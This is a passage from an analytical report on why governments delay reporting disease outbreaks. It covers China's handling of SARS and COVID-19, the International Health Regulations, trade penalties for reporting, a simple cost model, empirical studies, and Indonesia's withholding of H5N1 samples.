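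The dismissals made local officials take the disease seriously, but they did not make every official more honest. The Institute of Medicine describes a practice of making officials pledge personal responsibility for SARS cases in their area. The pledge gave an official with a new outbreak a strong reason to lie. Reported case counts fell soon after superiors demanded fewer cases.

### The rules and the reporting system that followed

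The 1969 health regulations did not cover SARS, and governments had been redrafting them for about a decade. The outbreak pushed them to finish, according to *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), a report by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request. Governments agreed on the new text in 2005.

Two of the main changes, the open-ended trigger and WHO's power to ask about rumors, correspond to failures in Guangdong. SARS probably made these changes easier to accept. It had infected more than 8,000 people worldwide, so many governments had seen how another country's silence could harm them. China's new leaders had just promised openness and would have found it awkward to defend the old rules. But the new rules could not change how city officials in China earn promotions.

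China tried to solve that problem by spending 700 million yuan on a network that let hospitals report infectious diseases within hours, directly to the national disease control center (China CDC). *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* reports that the network reached every disease control center and 98% of medical institutions above county level. In the invented example, such a system would remove all nine days of internal delay. The authorities also created a category for pneumonia of unknown cause, so that doctors could report a disease that did not have a name yet.

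The network had some successes. In 2013 officials had to file cases of a dangerous new bird flu within two hours of confirming them, and in November 2019 China CDC announced an outbreak of plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. These details come from a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. The article also quotes a 2019 speech in which Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, promised that there would never be "another Sars incident".

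The penalties for talking changed less. In May 2003, on the same day that Wen issued new rules requiring officials to report emergencies truthfully, a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread rumors about SARS could go to jail for up to five years.

### COVID-19, from the first hospital reports to the emergency declaration

Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology prepared for the US Congress. Others come from the Independent Panel and from Kang (2021), in *China Confronts COVID-19*, a set of Associated Press investigations based on leaked documents and recordings. The National Health Commission is China's health ministry.

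| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A Wuhan doctor, Zhang Jixian, reports three members of one family with unexplained pneumonia. A private laboratory tells another hospital that its patient has a new coronavirus. |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices. Both leak online within minutes. |
| 31 December | The city alerts Beijing and publishes a count of 27 cases. WHO headquarters sees the news online. |
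| 1 January 2020 | WHO formally asks China to verify the outbreak. Wuhan police announce that they have dealt with eight people for spreading rumors. |
| 2 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences the genome of the virus. |
| 3 January | China CDC sequences it too. The National Health Commission forbids laboratories to publish. China tells WHO of 44 cases. |
| 5 January | A Shanghai team sequences the genome and warns the commission that the virus probably spreads through the air passages. Wuhan reports 59 cases and no clear evidence of spread between people. |
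| 8–9 January | The Wall Street Journal reports a new coronavirus, and Chinese state media confirm it. |
| 11 January | The Shanghai team publishes the genome, and government laboratories follow within about a day. Wuhan cuts its count to 41 cases and announces the first death. |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China. |
| 14 January | The head of the National Health Commission privately tells provincial officials to prepare for a pandemic. |
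| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people. |
| 23 January | The authorities close off Wuhan. |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency. |

### Why the new system gave no alarm

By 30 December, local disease control offices in Wuhan had counted 25 cases, but the first entries did not appear in the national network until 3 January. Hospitals could report directly to Beijing, but they also answered to local party officials. Over the years they had got used to asking the local health authorities first, apparently to avoid embarrassing anyone. The New York Times article describes a leaked hospital report in which a district official told a doctor to report the new disease only after superiors had given notice.

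Beijing seems to have learned of the outbreak in much the same way as WHO. According to one account, Gao Fu saw the leaked notices online and raised the alarm. His agency later wrote that it had "learned of" the outbreak, and avoided saying that Wuhan had notified it. Wuhan contacted Beijing on 31 December, but by then the notices had spread widely on Chinese social media.

Evidence also supports a less political explanation for delay. *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* describes a 2016 test of the unexplained-pneumonia category at two Chinese hospitals. Researchers found 335 patients who met the definition, and doctors had reported none of them. Of those interviewed about the reason, 76% said they did not know about the reporting system, and 53% did not understand the definition. The definition also delays reporting, because a patient must first fail to improve after three to five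 days of antibiotics, according to *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems*. *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19* adds that Chinese surveillance relied on hospitals confirming cases, which is hardly possible before a test exists.

The network would therefore probably have missed the first few patients even under a completely honest government. But lack of awareness can't explain what happened once the city had its 25 cases, because by then the people responsible for reporting knew that something was wrong.

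In January, officials made reporting harder. From 3 January, they counted a patient as part of the outbreak only if the patient had a link to Wuhan's Huanan seafood market, where many early patients had worked, or to another patient who had been there. That rule excluded the people whose infections would have shown that the virus was spreading more widely. Huang, in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, cites a Chinese magazine report that officials in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, deleted two cases that a hospital had submitted on 9 January. Three days later, the province ruled that no hospital could report a case until city and provincial experts had confirmed it and the provincial health commission had approved. This ruling restored the middle levels that the designers of the reporting network had removed.

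Internal bulletins obtained by the Associated Press show no new cases registered nationally between 5 and 17 January. Kang notes that it is uncertain whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them. Huang cites China CDC officials who said Wuhan did report some unexplained pneumonia between 3 and 10 January. Sources also disagree on when COVID-19 entered the online system. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* gives 14 January, while *Insights from the comparisons of SARS-CoV and COVID-19 outbreaks* gives 20 January.

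The gap in reported new cases coincided with annual political meetings in Wuhan. The city published no updates while its own congress met from 6 to 10 January, and reported no new infections while the provincial congress met from 12 to 17 January. It then announced 4 new cases, 17 the next day and 136 the day after that. Beijing officials had hidden SARS during a political meeting, so the pattern is suspicious. But China CDC test kits reached Hubei on 16 January, and more testing would also have produced a jump in reported cases.

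### What Beijing did not know and what it held back

News of the outbreak itself traveled quite fast. Zhang Jixian raised the alarm on 27 December, Beijing knew by 31 December, and WHO had official information on 3 January. Internal delay was about four days and disclosure delay about three, compared with up to 36 and 22 days for SARS. The leak was part of the reason, since it ended the internal delay and made denial pointless.

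The genome is a clear case of delayed disclosure. China CDC had the full sequence on 3 January, but the government's laboratories released theirs only after Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had published on 11 January. The authorities shut Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification". The National Health Commission said it had restricted the laboratories for safety and had given four of them the same task to make sure the results agreed. Kang also reports a career motive for the delay, as some China CDC researchers wanted to publish first and the agency promotes staff for publishing in prestigious journals.

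The wait delayed confirmation of a case in Thailand. By 9 January, the scientist Supaporn Wacharapluesadee in Bangkok had decoded part of the virus's genome from a sick traveler, but she had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. When the Shanghai sequence appeared, the two matched completely, and Thailand informed WHO that day.

A Chinese scientist had tried to share a sequence even earlier. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China's Lack of COVID-19 Transparency* stresses that Lili Ren, a researcher at a state institute in Beijing, had sequenced the virus two weeks before China gave WHO the genome. But Ren had sent the data to a public American database on 28 December. American health officials said the submission lacked information they needed to publish it, according to Voice of America. The episode shows how early a state laboratory had the data, but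 it is weaker evidence of a plan to hide them, since Ren sent them to a database that publishes what it accepts.

The most important fact, that people were infecting each other, took the longest to come out. Zhang Jixian suspected it on 27 December, because three members of one family had the same pneumonia and were unlikely to have caught it separately. By 11 January at least seven health workers had the disease. But hospitals did not disclose infections among their staff, and Huang reports that the expert team Beijing sent on 8 January heard nothing about them. The team's leader caught the virus. On 19 January another team, led by the SARS veteran Zhong Nanshan, finally learned that a single patient had infected 14 staff at one hospital. Zhong announced on television the next day that the virus was spreading between people.

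By that reckoning, internal delay was more than three weeks and disclosure delay about one day. But Beijing had earlier warnings. The Shanghai team told the National Health Commission on 5 January that the virus was probably infectious. Yuen Kwok-yung, a Hong Kong microbiologist, found that it had spread within a family in Shenzhen. According to Kang, Yuen confirmed the family's infections on 12 January and informed disease control offices at every level, while Huang dates an urgent email from Yuen to the night of 17 January.

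The strongest evidence that national leaders withheld information comes from 14 January 2020. In a confidential teleconference that day, Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, who had vouched for Beijing's SARS figures in 2003, told provincial officials that the virus could possibly spread between people and that they must prepare for a pandemic. The next day, China CDC moved to its highest emergency level, but the head of its emergency center said on state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. The public received no stronger warning until 20 January.

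Some experts defend those six days. Ray Yip, who once headed the US disease control agency's office in China, did not think the delay unreasonable, because the government was already acting in private. Benjamin Cowling, a Hong Kong epidemiologist, warned that officials who raise a false alarm lose the public's trust. These are fair arguments about when to warn a city of 11 million people, but they are weaker reasons for delaying notice to WHO, which could have received the same assessment in confidence.

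The division of blame between Wuhan and Beijing is still in dispute. Huang thinks local leaders played a larger part than they had in SARS, and notes that the party removed the top officials of Wuhan and Hubei but nobody senior in the national health administration. The removals may reflect whom the party chose to blame more than who was responsible. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said that the law allowed a local official to release information only with permission. China's leader, Xi Jinping, later said he had given instructions on the epidemic as early as 7 January, which makes it hard to argue that Beijing was unaware of it. Responsibility probably differs by subject, since local officials suppressed case reports, while the national commission issued the order that kept the genome back.

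### What earlier action might have saved

Modeling studies suggest that short delays greatly increased infections in China. The New York Times article cites research finding that aggressive action one week earlier could have cut infections by two-thirds, and three weeks earlier by 95%. Huang cites an estimate of an 86% reduction for action two weeks earlier.

These figures are close to what the growth rate alone implies. The outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January, according to later China CDC data cited in the Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). It therefore doubled about every four days, so a week's delay more than tripled it.

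But the models measure the effect of action, such as travel restrictions and isolation, and a warning saves lives only if governments act on it. They also count only cases in China. Other governments had clear public notice of the danger from 20 January, yet the Independent Panel found that most still did not respond adequately after WHO declared an emergency ten days later. The US government had almost two months before its own epidemic became severe and used them badly. An earlier Chinese warning would certainly have helped Wuhan, but it is much harder to say how much it would have helped New York.

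### Whether China broke the health regulations

China's foreign ministry calls accusations of secrecy unfair, and the government says it reported the outbreak to WHO immediately. *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarizes an official white paper that lists a hospital report on 27 December, a public statement on 31 December and the release of the genome on 12 January. China's official timelines leave out the Shanghai team that published the genome first.

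The legal argument turns on several separate duties, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that China may never have notified WHO on its own initiative, as Article 6 requires. WHO's emergencies chief, Michael Ryan, said that headquarters found the news on an outbreak mailing list and then asked China. The New York Times reported that the government informed WHO's Beijing office on 31 December, but the Independent Panel says the office noticed Wuhan's public statement. If the Panel is right, China was answering a question when it gave WHO information on 3 January, not notifying it voluntarily.

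On timing alone, China has a reasonable defense. Beijing knew by 31 December, so 3 January just about fits within the three days that the regulations allow for assessment and notice. But Wuhan's own statement of 31 December described 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia, seven of them serious. Those facts already met two of the four tests for notification, and it is hard to see why China needed two more days to study them.

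WHO formally requested verification on 1 January, and China supplied information on 3 January. Article 10 requires a reply within 24 hours, although Ryan described the limit as 24 to 48 hours. China therefore seems to have been about a day late, unless it sent an earlier reply that neither side has published.

The strongest case against China is that it did not share information promptly and fully after the first notice. Article 6 requires follow-up information to be "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed". Under Article 7, a state must share all relevant information about an unusual event that may become an international emergency. China CDC had identified a new coronavirus by 3 January, but WHO could not announce the finding until 9 January, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. In recordings of internal meetings, WHO's representative in China, Gauden Galea, said that repeated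 requests for specifics had produced nothing.

China's delays of six days in reporting what the virus was, and of more than a week in sharing its genome, are difficult to reconcile with a duty to send available laboratory results promptly. China could reply that the rules did not mention genomes and that scientists needed time to check their results. It could also cite Ryan's private complaint to WHO colleagues that China was giving the minimum the law required, which implies that it was meeting the law. But Ryan was explaining why WHO had so little leverage, not giving a legal opinion. WHO was also praising China in public at the time, apparently in the hope of getting more data.

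Wuhan's false case counts raise the question of whether a state breaks its duty to notify when local officials hide cases from the national government. Wuhan reported 41 cases for days, while researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that 1,723 people there had fallen ill by 12 January. Article 6 covers only information available to the state, and Beijing could not have passed on any cases that Wuhan hid from it. But international law generally treats the acts of a city government as acts of the state, so China could have broken its duty through officials in Wuhan even if nobody in Beijing knew.

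James Kraska, a legal scholar at the US Naval War College, argued in March 2020 that China had violated the regulations and owed other countries compensation. David Fidler, a specialist in global health law, answered that governments have shown little interest in holding each other liable for the spread of disease. The two were partly arguing about different things, since a state can break a rule even if no other state wants to hold it liable.

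The official reviews avoided a verdict on China. The Independent Panel concluded that information about cases had not come quickly enough and that some of the duties to share it were too vague. Its interim report said local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*. A separate committee that reviewed the regulations found many states had failed to comply, above all with their duties to prepare. WHO's head had already complained in 2020 of "substantial delays" by states in notifying it and answering its verification requests, as Down To Earth's *Countries don't report disease outbreaks soon enough* reports.

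No international tribunal is likely to settle the question, since arbitration is compulsory only for states that have opted in.

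## What reporting costs a state, and how the cost changes behavior

Governments that report an outbreak promptly often lose trade and tourism as a result, and the loss can exceed the damage from the disease. Peru and India had both experienced this before China delayed reporting SARS.

### Four countries that paid for reporting

When Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, its South American neighbors immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru lost an estimated $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health care and lost productivity (Laxminarayan and Malani 2006, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*).

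India's experience with plague was worse. On 20 September 1994, a hospital in the western city of Surat admitted seven patients with pneumonia-like symptoms, and two died within a day. Cash and Narasimhan (2000), in *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, describe what followed. Officials declared plague at once instead of waiting a week for laboratory confirmation. As many as 500,000 people fled the area. Within a week, countries across Asia and the eastern Mediterranean had stopped flights to and from India. Bangladesh, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates stopped importing Indian food, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods, although WHO had asked for no restrictions on travel or trade. India lost at least 2.2 million tourists that season, and most estimates put its total losses at over $2 billion.

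The outbreak was probably much smaller than it first appeared. Officials counted 876 cases and 52 deaths, using a loose case definition to avoid missing anyone. A WHO team found evidence of only a limited outbreak in Surat, and an Indian public health institute later reported that no case met WHO's laboratory standard. Peru and Vietnam each had more confirmed cases of plague than India in 1993 and 1994, yet no country restricted their trade or travel. The penalty therefore seems to have depended more on panic than on the number of confirmed cases. A health minister who remembers Surat has good reason to wait for laboratory results next time, even if that delays the report by a week.

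Cholera and plague were on the short list of diseases that the old health regulations required states to report, so Peru and India incurred these costs by meeting a binding obligation.

Mexico reported a new influenza virus in 2009. *The economic impact of H1N1 on Mexico's tourist and pork sectors* (Rassy and Smith, 2013) estimates that the country lost almost a million overseas visitors and about $2.8 billion over five months, mostly because European travelers were slow to return. Pork output also fell for a time in most of the country. Official figures in The Independent's *2009 swine flu, financial crisis hurt Mexico tourism* show that tourism income fell from $13.3 billion in 2008 to $11.3 billion in 2009, but the global financial crisis accounts for part of that drop. Neither figure isolates the cost of reporting, because many tourists would have avoided the epidemic however they had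 learned of it. Article 43 of the current regulations could not have prevented most of the loss, because it limits what governments do and tourists make their own choices.

In November 2021 South Africa reported the coronavirus variant later named Omicron. Other countries immediately restricted travel from South Africa, as Think Global Health notes, although WHO advised against it. The losses are hard to measure because the pandemic had already reduced travel. A country can find a new variant only if its laboratories look for one, so the restrictions penalized good surveillance as well as openness.

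Such reactions are common. During both the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak, close to a quarter of states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's recommendations, according to Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*. Governments had hoped to prevent this by revising the health regulations. The revision began in 1995, partly because of the Peruvian and Indian cases, according to the briefing note *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*. But a ban can be popular at home. Leaders of democracies with weak health systems may use one as political cover, according to research that Ge (2025) cites in *Empowered by Information*. A government that imposes barriers can also later have an outbreak of its own to report. China and Vietnam restricted trade with countries that reported bird flu, and later had serious outbreaks themselves.

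### A simple model of the choice

The decision to report can be modeled as a comparison of two costs. Reporting costs *c*, the loss from other countries' reactions, less *a*, the aid that a report brings. Hiding the outbreak costs nothing if it succeeds. If outsiders discover the outbreak, which happens with probability *d*, the state suffers the same loss *c* plus a penalty *k* for having hidden it, and receives no aid. The expected cost of hiding is therefore *d*(*c* + *k*), and the state reports when

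*c* − *a* < *d*(*c* + *k*), or equivalently *d* > (*c* − *a*)/(*c* + *k*).

Suppose that *c* is 10, *a* is 2 and *k* is 5, in hundreds of millions of dollars. Reporting costs *c* − *a*, or 8, and being caught costs *c* + *k*, or 15, so the threshold probability of discovery is 8/15, or about 0.53. A government that estimates a 60% chance of discovery reports the outbreak, and one that estimates a 50% chance hides it. If other countries halve their restrictions, so that *c* is 5, the threshold falls to 3/10, or 0.30, and both governments report.

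| Case | *c* | *a* | *k* | Threshold for *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.53 |
| Milder restrictions | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.30 |
| More aid | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Double penalty | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.40 |
| No penalty | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| No penalty and no aid | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Milder restrictions encourage reporting even though they also make discovery less painful, because a state that reports loses *c* for certain, while a state that hides loses it only if caught. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 through the penalty alone would require raising *k* from 5 to almost 17. In the last row, a state gains nothing by reporting even if discovery is certain. If there is no formal punishment for concealment, *k* consists of whatever anger and distrust follow.

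The model leaves out the harm to a state's own people when it hides an emergency, because they go without foreign help and public warnings. If the government counts that harm as a loss of 3 whether or not outsiders find out, the starting threshold drops from 0.53 to 0.33. The drop is smaller for a government that cares little about its population.

It also leaves out the chance that the outbreak fades before anyone abroad notices. If a lasting outbreak has a 70% chance of discovery, but this one has a 40% chance of dying out first, the overall chance of discovery is only 42% and the government stays silent. This hope is strongest in the first days.

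Leaders may also give less weight to later losses. Reporting brings losses at once, while the losses from discovery may come months later and fall on a successor. A leader who gives later losses half weight counts the 15 lost on discovery as 7.5, which is less than the 8 lost by reporting today, and so would not report even if discovery were certain.

In reality, a government can also wait a day and decide again. Each short wait may look reasonable, so a government with the same incentives can end up reporting late when the model predicts it will never report.

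### What would make reporting pay

Laxminarayan and Malani built a fuller model, which includes the harm at home and the government's impatience. A country first decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks, then whether to report what it finds. Reporting brings immediate sanctions, but it also brings medical help that makes a local outbreak less likely to become a national epidemic. The model assumes no government can hide an epidemic. The country reports if the loss from sanctions is no greater than the government's loss from an epidemic multiplied by the reduction in its probability. For example, if help would cut that probability from 50% to 30% and the government values an epidemic at a loss of 60, it will accept sanctions of up to 12.

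In the model, a country with good hospitals of its own has less reason to report, because foreign help would change little. Outside funding for surveillance is a popular remedy for late reporting, but in the model it also just replaces what the country would have spent itself, unless the funding is larger than that amount. If donors insist on seeing the test results, a country that does not want to report has a reason to test even less.

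Punishing countries for hiding outbreaks is difficult because by the time WHO can show that a country failed to report one, it has usually become an epidemic. Trading partners have probably closed their borders by then, so trade sanctions would add little. Laxminarayan and Malani suggest promising development aid in advance and withdrawing it from countries that hide outbreaks. They concede that this would be expensive, and that it may be politically and morally impossible to cut aid to a country in the middle of an epidemic.

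The paper's most surprising result is that sanctions based on suspicion alone encourage reporting, because silence no longer protects a country's trade. The United States imposed this kind of sanction when it banned poultry from every country with infected birds, without waiting for a human case. In the simple model, if a country that hides an outbreak without being discovered still loses 2 from suspicion, the starting threshold falls from 0.53 to 0.46.

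Suspicion could also persuade countries to accept inspections. Suppose four countries have outbreak risks of 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%. Foreigners cannot tell them apart, so they treat each as having the average risk of 45%. WHO offers to check each country's test results and publish what it finds. The countries at 10% and 30% accept, because inspection will probably clear them. The average for the remaining two rises to 70%, so the country at 50% now gains by accepting too, and only the country at 90% refuses. But this result depends on surveillance catching every outbreak. Suspicion also harms countries that have nothing to report, and WHO would find it hard to defend such a policy to its members.

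A test that wrongly signals an outbreak brings real sanctions and useless aid, so inaccurate tests make governments less willing to report. Laxminarayan and Malani therefore argue that donors should pay for tests that give fewer false positives as well as tests that miss fewer cases. A quick, reliable plague test in Surat might have saved India much of the $2 billion it lost.

### Evidence that incentives change reporting

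The most direct evidence comes from meningitis in Africa, where the cost of reporting and the aid it brought changed at different times. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* covers reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After a large 1987 outbreak linked to the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements. Fewer countries reported meningitis from 1988, and the decline was larger among those that had reported relatively few cases before 1980. After another large outbreak in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks. Reporting then rose among countries that had not previously reported any.

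Both changes are in the direction the simple model predicts for a higher *c* followed by a higher *a*. The comparison follows the same countries over time, so lasting differences between them cannot explain the result. But vaccinating pilgrims may have reduced meningitis, which would lower the number of reports without any concealment. The 1996 epidemic may also have taught health workers to look for the disease. The evidence for aid seems somewhat stronger, because the vaccine scheme rewarded reporting directly.

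Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) tests the same idea across many diseases, using a dataset on the timeliness of outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014. To separate unwillingness from inability, Worsnop accounted for each country's capacity to detect an outbreak and found that motives for silence still predicted delay. According to Talwar and colleagues' summary, countries reported later if they were especially vulnerable to trade or travel barriers, or if their governments faced stronger political opposition at home.

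The study is good evidence that unwillingness delays reports on average. If delay came only from inability, vulnerability to a tourism ban should not matter among countries equally good at finding disease. But no index of laboratories and staff fully captures how well a country detects outbreaks, and any error in measuring this may look like unwillingness. The study also cannot show that a particular late report was deliberate, because vulnerability to sanctions gives a state a motive for silence but does not show that it chose silence.

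### Evidence on the risk of exposure

WHO's power under the 2005 health regulations to publish outbreak news without the state's consent raises *d* in the simple model. Ge's model implies that this reform should have increased reporting mainly among isolated states. In that model, powerful Western states respond to an outbreak with a mixture of aid and bans. They send more aid to a country with close ties to them and impose fewer bans, because cutting it off would hurt their own economies. Such a country reports an outbreak regardless of WHO's power to publish. An isolated country expects strict bans and little help, so it hides the outbreak unless WHO is likely to publish the news anyway.

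Ge counted 2,874 notices from WHO's Disease Outbreak News, published between January 1996 and May 2020, by year for 151 countries. Ge measured a country's isolation by how differently it votes from the United States in the UN General Assembly. After 2005, counts for more isolated countries rose relative to those for other countries. For each extra point of distance on the voting scale, the relative increase was about 8% in the simplest version of the analysis and 38% in the version with the most controls. Because most countries had no notices in a typical year, Ge added one to every count, so the percentages apply to the count plus one. Countries that voted differently from China or Russia showed no such increase.

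The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate more than triples when Ge allows each country its own trend over time. When Ge leaves out those trends and fixes isolation at its level before the reform, the effect is weak, and in one version it is not statistically significant. Ge also starts the new period in 2005, two years before the regulations took effect, partly because WHO had already published news of SARS without waiting for China's approval. This is sensible, but it makes the effect of the legal power hard to separate from the shock of SARS.

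The number of WHO notices is also an imperfect measure of states' willingness to report. Before the reform, WHO needed the state's confirmation to publish, so a notice implied some cooperation. Afterwards, the number could rise because WHO published without that confirmation. The result held when Ge removed the notices that gave no sign of government cooperation. Even so, a government may confirm an outbreak because WHO is about to announce it, so the remaining notices could reflect a reduced ability to hide outbreaks rather than a greater willingness to report them.

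The reaction to bird flu in American cattle in 2024 fits Ge's assumption that well-connected countries lose less by reporting. According to *International border restrictions during COVID-19 as global health security theatre*, Canada required tests on lactating cattle from the United States, and Colombia restricted beef from the affected states. These were much narrower than the embargoes on India, though a cattle disease also causes less panic than plague.

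### The African data

Most datasets cannot separate internal delay from disclosure delay. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) comes closer. It covers 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019 and records when the first patient fell ill, when the national authorities learned of the outbreak, and when the state first reported it to WHO. The time between the last two dates is almost exactly the disclosure delay.

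| Year the outbreak began | Median days from first illness to national authorities | Median days from national authorities to WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |

By 2019, national authorities heard about outbreaks much sooner but took longer to report them. Their capacity to detect outbreaks seems to have grown more than their willingness to disclose them, but they may also have needed the extra time to confirm what they had heard. A ministry that hears of an outbreak on day 4 probably has less evidence than one that hears on day 14. The data also have large gaps. Only 184 outbreaks had the dates needed to measure how long the news took to reach national authorities, and only 232 had the dates needed to measure how long those authorities took to report it. The share with complete dates fell over the period.

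Countries' income did not predict how quickly they notified WHO. The type of disease may matter more. National authorities notified WHO of half of the outbreaks of viral hemorrhagic fevers, a group that includes Ebola and Lassa fever, within a day of learning of them. The median for diseases spread by food, water or insects was three days. If fear of sanctions were the main cause of delay, we would expect slower reporting of hemorrhagic fevers, since few diseases alarm other countries as much as Ebola. Perhaps governments report these fevers quickly because they urgently need outside help (a high *a* in the simple model) or because the fevers are hard to hide for long (a high *d*), either of which can outweigh a high *c*.

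### Where the studies disagree

Ge found that isolated states reported more after the reform, while Kluberg and colleagues found no significant change in the speed of public communication after 2007. These results are compatible because Ge measured the number of notices, not how quickly governments communicated. Governments may have begun reporting outbreaks they would once have hidden without reporting outbreaks any faster.

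The evidence on political openness is mixed. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links internet use and a free press to shorter delays, but Kluberg and colleagues found no noteworthy trend by level of democracy. The choice of measure is part of the problem. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compares the dates on which WHO and ProMED-mail, an online outbreak alert service, posted reports of the same outbreaks. ProMED-mail was about four days faster on average, and the gap varied with civil liberties. But the gap can widen either because a government is slow or because local journalists are quick, so a country with an active press could look secretive by this measure even if its ministry reported as quickly as others.

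Studies also disagree about whether to focus on incentives or on capacity. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* concludes that incentives are likely to matter more in the long run than help with surveillance. The field epidemiologists in the 2026 survey by Talwar and colleagues put more weight on capacity. When asked what would help, 71% gave a high rating to training in what to report and how, and 71% to sufficient surveillance resources. Punishing people who fail to report received the fewest high ratings of any remedy listed, at 20%. When asked about obstacles, 36% said fear of economic damage had a high impact, and another 43% said it had some impact.

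The disagreement arises partly because the respondents worked at different levels of government. Many of these epidemiologists work in districts and provinces, where shortages of staff and training mostly lengthen internal delays. Talwar and colleagues cite earlier surveys and interviews in which officials in the national offices that report to WHO also complained of weak surveillance, but named damage to tourism and trade as an important barrier at their own level. However, one epidemiologist described investigating cholera in a town that depended on tourists, where the local authorities did not want to declare an outbreak.

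## Withholding as a bargaining tool: Indonesia's H5N1 samples

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because it wanted a share of the vaccines that companies made from them. It did so openly because withholding them secretly would have gained it nothing.

Other governments learn from a case report that an outbreak exists, where it is and how many people are ill. Laboratories need samples of the virus itself to track how it is changing, check whether drugs still work against it, and develop tests and vaccines. A country can therefore report every case on time and still deny others the means to prepare by keeping its samples.

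For about 50 years, countries had sent flu viruses to WHO's influenza network free of charge. According to CIDRAP News, a University of Minnesota news service, national laboratories sent the viruses to regional ones, which sent them on to four centers in Tokyo, Melbourne, London and Atlanta (*System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged*, 2007). Vaccine companies, most of them in industrialized countries, relied on the results. No treaty governed the network, which depended on goodwill.

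### Why Indonesia stopped

By early 2007 more people had died of H5N1 in Indonesia than in any other country. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, and three other Indonesian officials and scientists gave their side of the dispute in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008). CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) summarizes their complaints, which began well before any vaccine was involved. In March 2005 WHO issued guidance that its laboratories would ask a country's permission before publishing work on that country's viruses or passing them outside the network. But from April 2006, according to the Indonesian paper, foreign scientists presented results on Indonesian viruses without asking or even telling the government.

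In May 2006 H5N1 infected a group of relatives in Indonesia and killed seven of them, raising fears that a pandemic had begun. Critics attacked Indonesia for sharing genetic data on the virus with only a few researchers. The government responded by making the data public. It also stopped sending samples abroad to confirm cases, but kept sending them to the United States for risk assessment and vaccine development.

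Late that year, a journalist confirmed to Indonesian officials that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had given to WHO. Indonesia did not expect to be able to afford the vaccine. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared H5N1 viruses without the supplying countries' consent (Fidler 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). The Indonesian officials date the decision to withhold samples to January 2007, although WHO had received no viruses from Indonesia since the end of 2006.

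In February, after meeting WHO's David Heymann, Supari agreed to resume sharing samples, according to UN News' *Indonesia to resume supplying UN health agency with bird flu virus samples*. But the dispute continued, and Indonesia sent only occasional samples, including some from two fatal cases in Bali that September. It sent more in February 2008, apparently because President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono intervened after Supari accused the United States of misusing the viruses, according to Clinica's *Indonesia shares flu virus samples as crisis persists*. That May, Indonesia promised to share genetic sequences through a public database, but CIDRAP News' *Experts welcome Indonesia's vow to share H5N1 data* (2008) notes that WHO's laboratories had still received only a few samples.

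### Ownership, fairness and danger

Indonesia argued that the viruses belonged to it, citing the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that lets states control access to their genetic resources and set terms for their use. Fidler objects that the treaty was meant to help countries conserve useful plants and animals and profit from them, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to eradicate it. This is a good argument about the treaty's purpose, but the treaty's wording supports Indonesia more than Fidler allows. It defines genetic material to include microbes, and a virus from which a company can make a vaccine surely has "actual or potential value".

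The fairness argument did not depend on who owned the virus. Poor countries supplied samples that companies in rich countries turned into products the suppliers could not afford. At a WHO board meeting in January 2007, the Thai official Suwit Wibulpolprasert said that when a pandemic came, "they survive and we die". China had also refused to share flu viruses for a time in 2006, because Western scientists were getting the credit for Chinese discoveries.

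Heymann accused Indonesia of "putting the whole world at risk", according to WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples*. If the virus had begun to spread easily between people, laboratories might have been late to notice the change and start on a vaccine. Indonesians would probably have been among the first to die. Indonesia's complaint was about vaccines, but its refusal also affected surveillance, which helps every country. The two were hard to separate because the same network supplied both scientists and vaccine companies. Indonesia had tried sharing samples for limited purposes under WHO's guidance, but said that others had ignored the limits.

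### Whether the health regulations required samples

When Indonesia stopped sending samples, the 1969 health regulations were still in force, and they did not cover influenza. The revised regulations took effect on 15 June 2007. Indonesia had accepted them by not objecting before the December 2006 deadline, but until June it had only the general duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty it had agreed to join.

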